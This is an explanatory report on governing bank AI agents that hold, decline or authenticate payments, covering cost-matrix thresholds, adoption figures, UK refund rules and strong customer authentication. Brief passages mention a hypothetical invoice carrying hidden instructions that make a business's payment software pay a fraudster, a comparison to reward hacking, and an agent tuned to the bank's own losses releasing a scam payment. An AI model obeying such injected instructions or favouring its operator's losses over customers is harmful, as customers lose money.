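# Governing AI Agents That Make Payment, Fraud and Authentication Decisions in Banks

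## How a bank decides on a payment, and what an AI agent adds

Banks check payments for fraud before they send them, and software has done most of the checking for decades. Typically, a statistical model estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent, fixed rules turn that estimate into a decision, and staff review a small share of cases. Banks and their suppliers are now starting to use AI agents for this work. An AI agent is usually built around a large language model (the kind of model behind ChatGPT) and can look up information, choose what to do next and do it.

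In this report, a decision agent is a bank's own AI system that gathers evidence on a payment and then acts on it. A model that only returns a score is not a decision agent. The difference matters to customers because the same software can now both investigate their payment and stop it.

### One transfer, from instruction to settlement

Suppose a customer, Anna, uses her bank's app at 9:30 in the evening to send an instant payment of €4,800 to someone she has never paid before.

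The bank starts collecting evidence before Anna types the amount. At login it records which phone she is using, where the phone is, how she proved her identity, and whether anyone has recently changed her password or phone number. This evidence is harder to interpret if Anna uses a customer's agent, meaning software that starts or makes payments on a customer's behalf, because the device and the pattern of taps may no longer be hers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments from such agents, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

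Next, Anna's bank checks the payee by sending the name and account number she entered to the payee's bank, which replies whether they match. A mismatch produces a warning, but a match doesn't prove much, because a fraudster can open an account in a real name and give the victim that name.

The fraud model then combines the login data, the amount, the hour, the payee and Anna's payment history into a score, say between 0 and 1. The bank bases its decision on that score. If it approves the payment, it debits Anna's account and sends the payment over a rail, the network that carries money between banks. The payee's bank credits the payee, and the two banks settle what they owe each other, within seconds on an instant rail and in later batches on slower ones.

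Investigation comes last, sometimes weeks later. If Anna reports a fraud, her bank asks the receiving bank to return whatever is left, decides whether to refund her, and labels the payment as fraudulent in its records. These labels become training data for the next version of the model. A genuine payment that the bank blocked may get no label, because nobody sees what would have happened if it had gone through.

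### The possible decisions, and the time for them

The bank can do six things with Anna's transfer:

- **Approve** it, and the money leaves.
- **Decline** it. The refusal covers this payment only, and she can try again.
- **Hold** it, a temporary stop on one payment while someone or something looks further.
- Ask for **step-up authentication**, an extra identity check because the login or payment looks risky. European law already requires strong customer authentication, a check on two independent factors, for many electronic payments.
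- **Reroute** it through another network, processor or queue than the one it would normally take, for instance from an instant rail to a slower one.
- **Freeze** the account, which blocks some or all use of it. Anna's rent may then stop along with the suspicious transfer.

The time a bank has to decide depends on the payment rail. Under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024, an instant transfer in euros must reach the payee's account within ten seconds of the bank receiving the order, at any hour of any day. Anna's bank has less than ten seconds to decide, because the receiving bank needs some of that time. An ordinary euro transfer may take until the end of the next business day. In the UK, the Faster Payments system usually delivers in seconds, though a payment can take up to two hours. The two American instant networks, FedNow and RTP, also work in seconds, while the automated clearing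 house (ACH) moves payments in batches that settle the same day or over the next day or two. For a card payment, the bank that issued the card has a second or two to approve or decline, and the money moves later. These are the times for carrying out a payment, and separate law covers how long a bank may hold a suspicious one.

A bank can decline a payment or ask for an extra fingerprint check within a few seconds, but a phone call to the customer takes longer. On an instant rail, a bank that wants to call must therefore stop the payment first, and it may never recover the money once it lets the payment go.

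### Two kinds of fraud and two kinds of error

In unauthorised fraud, someone other than the customer makes the payment, using a stolen password or a hijacked phone number. In an authorised payment scam, a fraudster tricks the customer into making the payment. For example, a man may have rung Anna, claimed to work in her bank's fraud department, and told her to move her savings to a "safe account" tonight.

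The two kinds of fraud call for different evidence. Login and device data are good for detecting a stranger in Anna's account. In the scam, Anna logs in herself with her own phone and fingerprint, so an extra identity check confirms her identity and the money still goes to the fraudster. To catch the scam, the bank has to learn something about the payee's account or about why Anna thinks she is paying.

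Anna may also be making a genuine payment to a roofer. If the bank treats that payment as fraudulent, it has made a false positive, such as a false decline. Letting a scam payment through is a false negative. The bank has to weigh the harm from each kind of error when it decides how suspicious a payment must be before it is treated as fraud.

Often the bank will not know which case it is in, and this affects what it should let software conclude. At an industry summit in Mumbai in October 2026, Paritosh Wechalekar of the consultancy Accenture distinguished identifying a possible fraud from declaring a payment fraudulent, since legitimate payments can look unusual too (Mathur, *AI agents could transform banking, but risks remain, say industry experts*). A suspicion of fraud can support a hold, but a freeze is much harder to justify on suspicion alone.

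### The same transfer under three designs

One way a bank decides on a payment is by applying fixed rules that analysts write. A rule might hold any transfer above €3,000 to a payee the customer added that day. It would stop Anna's €4,800 transfer whether she is paying a fraudster or a roofer. Anyone can read the rule, and it gives the same answer every time. But fraudsters can work out the limit and ask their victims for two payments of €2,900 instead.

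A machine-learning score backed by fixed rules does better on most payments, because the model can weigh hundreds of details at once. Engineers train it on past payments that investigators have marked as fraudulent or genuine. The main method is gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. It accounted for 32% of all the AI uses that firms reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a market study for the research centre FinRegLab, explains that fraud-screening models of this kind are generally static, meaning the same inputs produce the same output until developers update the model with newer data.

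Suppose the model scores Anna's transfer at 0.71. The bank's rules approve scores below 0.5, require step-up authentication for scores up to 0.8, and hold anything higher. Anna gives her fingerprint and the money leaves. That is fine if she was paying the roofer, but if she was talking to the man who claimed to be from the fraud department, the bank has sent him her savings even though every component worked as intended.

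A decision agent might start from the same 0.71. It is given a goal, such as resolving the alert within the bank's fraud policy, and tools, which are other programs and databases it can call. It looks up what the bank can see of the payee's account and finds that the account is nine days old and has received four large transfers from strangers since noon. Because of that result, it asks Anna in the app what the payment is for. She answers that the bank's fraud team told her to make it. The agent sends a hold command to the payment system, tells Anna why, and opens a case for an investigator. If the account had belonged to a roofing firm with twelve years of ordinary business, the agent might have approved the payment after a single lookup.

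The agent adds the ability to choose which evidence to look at and to act on its own conclusion. It does not have to replace the older model. Quick and colleagues describe agentic systems that use conventional machine-learning models alongside language models, and in Anna's case the agent reads the fraud score first.

In exchange, the bank gives up repeatability, among other things. Language models draw their output from probabilities, so the same inputs can produce different answers. Quick and colleagues also warn that validating each component separately may not reveal how the components behave together. Where several agents share the work, someone has to set which of them act, in what order and with what information. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, calls this arrangement "orchestration" and treats it as a hidden layer of policy, because changing it can change the outcome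 even when the underlying model stays the same. A bank could thus start treating Anna's transfer differently without changing its written fraud rules or its model.

The agent also adds delay, because each lookup and each round of reasoning between lookups takes time. Anna needs more than ten seconds just to read a question and type a reply. On an instant rail, the agent must either manage with one or two lookups or work on a payment that the bank has already stopped. Stopping the payment first leaves time for a proper inquiry, but it delays every genuine payment the agent looks into.

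### How much authority the agent has

The word "agent" does not settle how much the system may do alone. Han distinguishes four levels of delegated authority and applies them to lending, trading, compliance and similar work. On Anna's transfer they would look like this:

| Level | What the system does | What is left to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Gathers the login data and the payee's history into a summary | The whole decision |
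| Recommend | Adds advice: hold, probable "safe account" scam | Deciding, and placing the hold |
| Act with approval | Prepares the hold and places it once an analyst agrees | Saying yes or no |
| Act autonomously | Places the hold itself | Review afterwards, if any |

The same model can be used at any of these levels. Han argues that the burden of proof grows with the software's authority. If the software only summarised the case, the bank can ask the analyst why she stopped the payment, but if the software stopped it, the bank has to reconstruct the reason from whatever data it stored.

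A bank can set different levels for different actions. It could let the agent demand an extra identity check on its own, hold a payment with approval, and only recommend a freeze. Speed limits these options, however. If an analyst has to approve an action on an instant payment, the payment must wait, so "act with approval" in practice means an automatic hold followed by a human decision. The glossary of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) distinguishes autonomous systems in which a person can intervene from fully autonomous ones, but the difference is small when an approval takes two seconds, because a person has little time to intervene.

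### How many banks use them

The most widely quoted figure comes from the same Cambridge report, based on a survey of 203 fintechs (digital-first financial firms) and 149 traditional financial institutions between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these respondents, 52% reported active adoption of agentic AI, with 29% running pilots and 23% at the later stages the report calls scaling and transforming. Both shares are percentages of all respondents, but a Reuters story carried by TechCentral (2026) gives the 23% as a share of adopters alone, which makes the technology look less mature than the firms reported.

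For this figure, the Cambridge Centre defines agents strictly, as systems that pursue a goal through several autonomous steps, choosing tools and revising their approach as results come in. But the question covered the whole firm, so an agent that writes software counts as much as one that stops payments. The sample also includes insurers, asset managers and crypto firms as well as banks. Among traditional institutions, the share was 45%. On a separate question, the share using any type of AI for fraud detection, including pilots, was 57%. The share of banks with an agent deciding on fraud can't be calculated from these two numbers. Participation was voluntary, firms rated themselves, and the researchers warn that enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

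The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey, run with the FCA, that sheds some light on how much authority firms give AI agents. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, mostly to recommend actions to people who then decided and acted. Only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the detailed findings come from 105 firms and describe only those firms. If the 2% is a share of the same 105, it represents about two firms.

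I would put more weight on that 2% than on either the 52% or the 80%,

 because it measures what the software may do, while the larger figures record only that a firm has some. It still leaves a gap. Sending money and stopping it are different powers, and a bank that would never let an agent initiate a payment might let one place a hold.

Vendors' numbers deserve more caution. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, of whom 41% said their bank used agentic AI. Two of the three organisations behind the survey, SAS and Microsoft, sell AI systems to banks. The Cambridge Centre cites the chipmaker NVIDIA's finding that 21% of financial institutions had agents in production and 42% were "using or assessing" agentic AI, a category that includes firms that have bought nothing. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the trade association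 techUK, claims live deployments in fraud, financial crime and payments. A live deployment in fraud may be either an agent that stops transfers or one that drafts an investigator's notes.

Some accounts use "agentic" as a new label for older automation. In *Big Firms Bet on Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Payments*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, Shaffer credits agentic AI with risk scoring that can automatically block access, require extra authentication or escalate an alert. A risk score with three thresholds can do the same. Shaffer also describes agents that choose between FedNow, real-time payments and ACH according to cost, speed, liquidity or fraud risk, but ordinary routing software can do this from a list of priorities. Neither function needs an agent unless the system also decides for itself what evidence to fetch. The products Shaffer names, which PayPal,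 Mastercard and Visa have launched, serve shoppers' and merchants' agents and do not decide a bank's fraud cases.

Quick and colleagues also found the word stretched in the opposite direction, with some firms calling a system an agent when it gives advice but cannot act. They conclude that actual adoption is hard to gauge. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published a consultation paper in 2026. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists fraud detection among banks' uses of traditional AI and describes banks as more cautious about core decisions in customer-facing business. Reuters, covering the same paper, wrote that firms already use agentic AI for fraud detection. Both accounts can be true if most of those agents help investigators and do not act on the payment itself.

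The nearest official figure for how many fraud decisions are fully automatic is old and covers more than fraud. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey of 118 firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous, while 33% of firms used AI for fraud detection. The first two percentages count uses of every kind, from chatbots to insurance pricing, rather than decisions, so a filter that decides on a million card payments a day counts as one use. Nobody can review a card payment in the second or two the bank has to answer, so ordinary software must already decide nearly all of them, and it did so long before anyone called it an agent.

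## How the threshold for stopping a payment is set

How suspicious a payment must be before a bank stops it depends on how much the bank thinks each kind of error costs. The table of those costs is the cost matrix. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, use the simplest version, where c_FN is the cost of a false negative and c_FP the cost of a false positive:

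| | Payment is genuine | Payment is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Bank approves | 0 | c_FN |
| Bank declines | c_FP | 0 |

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a payment has probability p of being fraudulent. If the bank approves it, the expected cost is p × c_FN. If the bank declines it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Declining is cheaper when

p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP,

which rearranges to

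p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

In a simulated example, Aldridge and Krawciw set the cost of a false decline at 0.1 and the cost of a missed fraud at 1. The threshold is then 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9.1%. A bank with these costs should decline a payment that has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, even though it is probably genuine. Among payments right at the threshold, the bank stops ten genuine ones for each fraud, because a missed fraud costs ten times as much as a false decline.

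Anyone who knows a bank's threshold can also use the formula to calculate the cost ratio it implies, even if nobody at the bank chose that ratio. Anna's bank held payments that scored above 0.8. If that score were a true probability, the bank would be treating a wrongful hold as four times as costly as a missed fraud, which is hard to believe. More likely, the score is not a probability, and perhaps one in twenty payments that score 0.8 is fraudulent. Engineers therefore have to calibrate the model before they use the formula, by checking how often past payments with each score were fraudulent.

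A working matrix needs more rows than this one, because a short hold harms a genuine customer less than a decline does, and a freeze harms them more. If the harm from a missed fraud is still set at 1, a wrongful hold at 0.02 and a wrongful freeze at 2, the thresholds are fraud probabilities of about 2% for a hold and 67% for a freeze. The amount also matters, because the loss from a missed fraud grows with the payment while the harm from stopping it may not. A threshold that suits a €40 purchase will usually be too high for a €4,800 transfer.

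A decision agent complicates the calculation because it can look for more evidence before deciding. A payment's estimated probability of fraud might move from 9% to 1% or 60% once the agent has checked the payee's account, so the bank needs one threshold for looking further and another for stopping the payment. A language model may not calculate either threshold. If it is told to hold a payment when a scam "seems likely", the cost ratio depends on how the model interprets "likely". The bank can still estimate that ratio by running the agent on thousands of past payments with known outcomes and finding the fraud rate at which it begins to stop them.

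### Why most stopped payments are genuine

Fraud is rare, so even an accurate system is usually wrong when it stops a payment. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, a system that catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the genuine payments will stop 800 frauds and 4,995 genuine payments. About 14% of its stops are correct.

This system's false-positive rate is 0.5% when measured as the share of genuine payments that are stopped, and 86% when measured as the share of stopped payments that are genuine. The supplier could advertise the first figure and a critic could cite the second, and both would be correct. Comparing rates from two banks means little until it is clear which measure each bank uses.

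If the system caught all 1,000 frauds, the share of stops that are right would rise only from 14% to 17%, whereas halving the wrongful flags would raise it to 24%. If fraud were ten times rarer, the share would fall below 2%. Real scams of this kind, known in Britain as authorised push payment (APP) scams, can be rarer than the example assumes. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a review for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), puts the number of scam payments over Faster Payments at around 35,000 a month, out of hundreds of millions.

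A system that is wrong six times in seven when it stops a payment can still be worth running, depending on what its errors cost. Suppose a wrongful stop costs 0.1 units and a missed fraud costs 1. Letting every payment through would cost 1,000 units, one for each fraud. With the system running, the 200 missed frauds cost 200 and the wrongful stops cost about 500, for a total of 700. If a wrongful stop costs 0.2, however, the total rises to about 1,200, and the bank would do better to switch the system off. The break-even cost of a wrongful stop is 0.16, but many banks have never properly estimated what a wrongful stop costs them.

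The simulation by Aldridge and Krawciw gives a similar result from very different inputs. About 4% of its payments are fraudulent, and the agent declines 12.5% of all payments, including 11% of the genuine ones. Roughly one in seven of the declined payments is fraudulent. The payments are simulated, though, and a real bank that declined one payment in eight would soon lose customers.

Real figures are harder to compare. Frontier Economics obtained monthly scam data from 23 UK payment firms covering 95% of Faster Payments traffic, but the firms gave no comparable figures for false positives, how often they hold payments, or how many genuine payments they delay. One firm said it held more payments after the UK's refund rules began and that fewer genuine payments now trigger a hold. That is encouraging, but it can't be compared with the 14%.

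### Why banks measure one cost and guess the other

The British data has this gap because scam losses are easier to record than the harm done by stopping legitimate payments. A scam victim reports the loss, the bank may have to refund it, and the amount appears in the accounts. When a bank stops a customer's payment to a roofer, the customer might pay with another card, spend an hour on the phone, or change banks six months later without saying why. Aldridge and Krawciw describe this harm as diffuse and delayed, and say it is often missing from the objective that engineers tune the model to meet.

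Blocked payments are often never labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, so a bank that wants to count its false positives has to collect the labels itself. It could ask each customer whether the payment was genuine and record the answer. It could also let through a small random sample of payments just above the threshold and count how many turn out to be fraudulent. Sampling this way might be acceptable for a €30 card purchase, but would be very hard to defend for a transfer of a pensioner's savings.

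A fraud team that managers judge only on losses has a reason to keep lowering the threshold, since each extra block can only improve its figures. Aldridge and Krawciw compare this to reward hacking, in which an AI system finds an unintended way to do well on a stand-in for what its designers wanted. The comparison is a little loose, because the fraud model does exactly what its engineers told it to do. But they are right that a bank can have a written target for false declines while its software follows a quite different cost ratio, and nothing in the software will enforce the target.

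### Should someone else approve the cost matrix?

Aldridge and Krawciw propose that banks treat the matrix as a risk policy. Before launch and at every retraining, the bank would write down c_FP and c_FN, or their ratio, and have people outside the team responsible for the model's accuracy approve the values. It would keep separate version histories for the matrix and the model, so that a change in the ratio is recorded as a policy change rather than a routine update. It would also test whether false positives disproportionately affect groups that share a protected characteristic such as ethnicity.

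The last test addresses the danger that a model can reduce missed fraud by declining more payments from certain places, or from people with certain names, even if nobody gives it data on ethnicity. In Aldridge and Krawciw's simulation, false declines shifted heavily onto one group while the overall decline rate stayed the same. Their evidence from real customers comes from American mortgages, where researchers found that machine-learning models widened the differences in credit outcomes between and within racial and ethnic groups. Fraud models could plausibly do something similar, but Aldridge and Krawciw have no data from a bank's fraud system to show it.

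Independent approval and version control take little effort and don't require anyone to know the correct cost of an error. A reviewer can object to a €5 cost for a wrongful hold without proving that it should be €80. With a decision agent, the version history would also have to cover the written instructions, because changing a sentence in them can alter the cost ratio without changing the matrix.

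Setting the right price for a false positive is much harder. Suppose the bank holds Anna's rent, and she pays a €40 late fee, loses an evening to phone calls and annoys a landlord who will decide next year whether to renew her lease. The bank could find out about the fee, but it can't put a price on the landlord's annoyance and will probably never hear about it. On the €4,800 transfer, pricing a false positive at €20 gives a threshold of 0.4%, while pricing it at €500 gives 9.4%. Reviewers can't determine which price is correct, but they can require the bank to choose one and justify it.

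The matrix can also understate harm to customers. Aldridge and Krawciw call c_FP "customer harm", but their examples are lost lifetime value, reputational damage and the cost of switching to a competitor. The first two are losses to the bank. A tenant who never has more than €300 in her account earns the bank very little, so by this measure stopping her rent payment costs almost nothing. An independent reviewer could approve such a matrix, and the customers with the least money would then be the cheapest to block. For c_FP to measure harm to customers, the bank has to include costs that fall on them and not on the bank.

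One matrix will not suit every customer either. A UK payment firm told Frontier Economics that delays to business payments can disrupt payroll, supply chains and property transactions, which is much more serious than delaying the purchase of a concert ticket. The harm from a missed scam also depends on the customer's wealth, because losing £20,000 does more damage to someone who has £20,000 than to someone who has £1 million.

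However, assigning a different cost to the harm for each kind of person leads to unequal treatment. Another firm told Frontier Economics that it concentrates its checks on customers who are likely to be scammed, such as elderly people with large balances who are not good with technology. A cost matrix could justify this practice, but a test for unequal effects would flag it. Even a single threshold produces more false positives in a group that fraudsters target more often, if the model learns to score that group as riskier. Aldridge and Krawciw require banks to analyse such differences but don't say how large a difference is acceptable. A workable compromise is to vary the costs by type of payment, with separate rows for salaries, rent, house purchases and first transfers to a new payee. A table with a dozen rows is short enough for reviewers to check, unlike one with a row for every customer.

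### How refund rules move the threshold

So far c_FN has meant the whole loss from a fraud. A bank that looks only at its own costs will count just the part it has to pay, and the law largely determines how big that part is.

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised payment scams on Faster Payments, with similar rules for CHAPS, the system for large same-day payments. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, as Frontier Economics sets out. The required refund is capped at £85,000 per claim, and the sending firm may deduct an excess of up to £100. Firms can refuse to refund customers who did not take enough care, unless vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. Before this, many large banks followed a voluntary code. In 2023, its members refunded 68% of their customers' losses to these scams, while firms outside the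 code, excluding TSB, which had its own guarantee, refunded 17%.

The table shows how the threshold for a £4,800 transfer changes with these shares if the bank prices a wrongful stop at £50. The £50 figure is invented, and the table leaves out the excess and any money the bank recovers.

| Share of the loss the bank pays | Its cost if it misses the scam | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | Never worth stopping |
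| 17% | £816 | 5.8% |
| 50% | £2,400 | 2.0% |
| 100% | £4,800 | 1.0% |

A firm that used to refund 17% now has reason to stop payments at about a third of the level of suspicion it needed before. The change is larger for the receiving bank, which generally paid nothing under the old arrangements. A bank that had been refunding 68% on its own has slightly less reason to stop payments than before, because the receiving bank now pays half. Banks that were already refunding victims told Frontier Economics that the rules reinforced what they already did. Firms outside the old code were more likely to describe major new investment. One responded to the new liability with a review led by its chief executive, new machine-learning models and a way to hold and release risky payments. Another said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before".

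The value of scams also fell. Frontier Economics estimates that it was about 21% lower per month after the rules began than in 2023, a drop of £73m a year, with the largest falls at firms that had had the most fraud. The PSR (2026) reports that between 7 October 2024 and 31 March 2026 firms returned 88% of the money lost, or £316m. They rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had been careless, so a bank can't count on that exception to reduce its costs. Frontier Economics gives a lower refund rate of 65%, up from 54%, because it also counts scams that the rules don't cover.

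In announcing the review, the PSR attributed the £73m fall to the policy. Frontier Economics concludes only that the policy caused at least part of the fall, because the rules applied to every firm at once and left no unaffected group for comparison. It also cannot yet assess slow scams such as fake investments, which victims may take more than a year to report. Refunds reached £72.6m in the first quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total so far, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). This does not necessarily mean scams are rising again, since refunds can come months after the scam.

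A bank's incentive to stop a payment extends only as far as its liability. More than 99% of claims fall below the reimbursement cap, but if a customer loses £200,000, the sending bank must reimburse only £42,500, half the cap. The rules do not cover payments abroad or to crypto exchanges. Losses to international scams rose by £39m a year between 2023 and 2025, and most people Frontier Economics interviewed thought that fraudsters were at least partly moving to other payment routes.

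The value of c_FN, the cost of missing a fraud, that a bank's decision agent should use is also unclear when a fraudster deceives a customer's own software. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical small business whose software pays an invoice containing hidden instructions from a fraudster. The UK rules cover a fraudster who deceives a consumer, but they don't make clear what happens when the fraudster deceives the consumer's software.

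The EU has chosen a refund right that covers fewer scams but pays in full. Its Payment Services Regulation is not yet law. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026, and The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December 2026 as the provisional date for Parliament's vote. If the EU publishes the text between mid-January and the end of March 2027, the main refund rules will apply between November 2028 and January 2029. A bank will then have to refund the full amount when a fraudster poses as the customer's own payment provider, provided the customer promptly tells the bank and the police. According to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), the bank will have to prove any fraud or gross negligence by the customer. The right does not cover romance scams, investment scams or scams in which the fraudster poses as a police officer.

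Under the new right, Anna's bank would owe her the whole €4,800 if the caller had claimed to work in its fraud department, but nothing if the payment resulted from a romance scam. The two payments look the same when she makes them. If a decision agent asks the customer what the payment is for, the answer may reveal which kind of scam it is. If the bank has set the agent to minimise the bank's own losses, that goal would then favour releasing the romance payment. A cost matrix that counts the customer's full loss removes that incentive, and an independent reviewer could insist on one.

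### How aggressively should a bank block?

One argument for blocking payments aggressively is that a bank can release a held payment but can rarely recover one it has sent. UK sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable scam claims, according to Frontier Economics. The losses are also large, with authorised payment scams over Faster Payments accounting for £460.9m of the £1.3bn in reported UK fraud losses in 2025. Across the European Economic Area, payment fraud losses rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024.

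A refund does not undo all the damage of a scam. In a survey of UK scam victims, 85% reported lasting effects, including 49% who said they trusted other people less and 21% who felt depressed or anxious. Frontier Economics estimates that there are now about 34,800 fewer scams a year, which would spare about 29,600 people lasting effects if the survey's 85% applies. Customers seem to tolerate the extra checks. The ombudsman that handles complaints against UK financial firms reported relatively few about delays, and the number of Faster Payments grew by 12% in the first year of the refund rules.

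In the base-rate example, the £460.9m came from almost half a million scams, an average of a little over £900 each. At the break-even ratio of 0.16, a system that is wrong six times in seven still prevents more harm than it causes if the average wrongful stop does less than about £150 of harm. Many short delays surely do the customer far less harm than that.

Setting the threshold by average cost can hide severe harm to some customers. A delayed payroll run can affect dozens of people, and a customer whose bank wrongly freezes her account may be unable to pay for anything. The refund rules compensate scam victims but not people whose genuine payments the bank stopped. Blocking may also move some fraud elsewhere rather than prevent it. Frontier Economics estimates the quantified net benefit of the UK rules at £17m to £29m a year, after £44m to £56m in extra costs for firms. If it attributes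 the entire rise in international scams to the rules, and assumes that slow scams have fallen like the others, the result ranges from a loss of £4m to a gain of £8m.

Even that calculation doesn't quantify the harm from genuine payments that banks delay or decline, because nobody had robust data on it. Between 850,000 and 1.45 million extra wrongful stops a year would cancel out the £17m to £29m if each one cost a customer £20. Frontier Economics also left out benefits it couldn't quantify, such as the distress victims avoided and any growth in fraud the rules prevented. It thinks the true balance is probably positive.

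The evidence for blocking is strongest for brief holds on large payments, such as a £4,800 transfer to a new payee. It is much weaker for freezing accounts, where a single mistake can easily cause more than £150 of harm.

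## When the system adds an identity check

When a bank is unsure about a payment, it can use step-up authentication to ask for more proof of identity before approving or refusing it. If the right person answers quickly, the extra check does far less harm than a decline. A bank that varies the proof it demands according to the risk is using risk-based authentication. Anna might see no extra check when she logs in on her own phone, but need a code from a card reader when she logs in from an unfamiliar laptop.

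### What counts as a strong check

The law in the EU and the UK requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments, so banks there can't set the level of proof by risk alone. The customer has to supply factors from at least two of three categories: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). The FCA's (2020) technical standards for the UK also require the factors to be independent, so that learning the password doesn't help a thief get past the fingerprint check.

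A successful check produces a code that works once, for one amount and one payee, and the bank must show the customer both. If malware changes the payee afterwards, the code stops working. The code doesn't protect Anna if she typed in the fraudster's account number herself.

The standards also require a bank to block further attempts, at least temporarily, after no more than five failed checks in a row. The bank must not reveal which factor was wrong. A decision agent that talks to customers could break this rule by telling someone that the password was right but the code was not.

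Strong checks seem to reduce the fraud they were designed for. The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026) reports a webinar in which Karl Illing of the consultancy msg for banking said that strongly authenticated card payments have about half the fraud rate of other card payments. Two differences between the groups distort this comparison in opposite directions. Banks skip the check on payments that look safe, which makes the check look less effective than it is. But the unchecked group also includes many payments to merchants outside the European Economic Area, where card fraud is 17 times as high, which makes the check look more effective.

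### Which payments can skip the check

The law exempts several kinds of payment from the strong check. In the UK, a customer can make an online payment of up to £25 without one, as long as such payments since the last check total no more than £85 or number no more than five. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the EU's technical standards, sets the EU limits at €30 and €100. Banks may also skip the check for payees the customer has listed as trusted, for repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee, and for transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same bank.

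For larger payments, the main exemption is transaction risk analysis. The bank scores each payment in real time and may skip the check if the risk is low. It can't use the exemption if it finds unusual spending, an unusual device, malware, a known fraud pattern, a payer in an abnormal location or a payee in a high-risk location.

How large an exempt payment may be depends on the bank's own fraud rate:

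| Largest exempt payment | Maximum fraud rate, online card payments | Maximum fraud rate, online credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| £85 or €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| £220 or €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| £440 or €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

For each type of online payment, the fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments, over a rolling 90 days. It includes payments that went through a strong check and fraud where the bank later recovered the money. The standards define one overall rate for each type of payment, but firms have disagreed about this, and someone asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) whether a firm could calculate a separate rate for each band.

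Suppose a bank handles £1 billion of online card payments in 90 days, of which £500,000 is fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, below the 0.06% limit, so it can exempt payments of up to £220 from strong checks. If fraud rises to £700,000, the rate is 0.07%, and the bank must report this to the FCA immediately. If the rate stays above 0.06% for two consecutive quarters, the bank can no longer exempt payments between £85 and £220, and customers making them will need a strong check unless another exemption applies. The bank can exempt these payments again after one quarter at or below the limit.

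A missed fraud therefore uses up part of the allowance that lets other customers pay without a check, on top of the refund the bank pays. Since the rate is based on value, one missed fraud of £4,800 uses as much of the allowance as 80 frauds of £60.

These rules are changing. The FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025), an amendment in force since 19 March 2026, replaced the fixed limits on contactless payments with a low-risk test without changing the bands. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) repeats a commitment to revoke the regulations behind strong authentication so that the FCA can write rules based on outcomes. In the EU, the existing standards remain in use until the new Payment Services Regulation applies, probably from late 2028. That regulation will require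 both the payer's and the payee's bank to monitor payments in real time.

### Choosing between no check, a check and refusal

Before a decision agent compares costs, it has to check whether the law allows the bank to skip the identity check. Anna's €4,800 transfer to a new payee is far above the largest exempt amount, so her bank must authenticate her however safe the payment looks. The bank may be free to skip the check for a €60 pair of shoes. Ordinary code can and should apply the limits and the six warning signs, because a language model that sometimes gets a limit wrong would put the bank in breach of the law. The standards also require the bank to combine the risk factors into a score for each payment, so a language model's output that a purchase "looks fine" would not be enough.

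Where the bank does have a choice, it can extend the two-action threshold from the previous section to three actions. Suppose a missed fraud costs 500, a false decline costs 20 and a check costs 0.20 to run. Also suppose that 20% of fraudsters pass the check, and 5% of honest customers fail it or give up. These numbers are invented, but they show how the choice works. If p is the probability of fraud, the expected costs are:

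- approve: 500p
- decline: 20(1 − p)
- check: 0.20 + 100p + (1 − p)

The 100p term is the cost of fraudsters who pass the check, 20% of 500p. The (1 − p) term is the cost of honest customers who fail it, 5% of 20(1 − p). The check costs less than approving when p is above about 0.3%, and less than declining when p is below about 15.8%.

| Probability of fraud | Approve | Check | Decline | Cheapest |
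|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 1.30 | 19.98 | Approve |
| 1% | 5.00 | 2.19 | 19.80 | Check |
| 5% | 25.00 | 6.15 | 19.00 | Check |
| 30% | 150.00 | 30.90 | 14.00 | Decline |

If this bank could only approve or decline, it would decline any payment with a fraud probability of 3.8% or more. The check lets it accept many payments it would otherwise have declined, but it also interrupts many customers whose payments it would otherwise have approved immediately. At very low fraud probabilities, nearly all of the check's cost comes from honest customers who don't complete it, and very little from the 0.20 spent running it. A bank improving its checks should therefore usually try to make them easier to complete before trying to make them cheaper to run.

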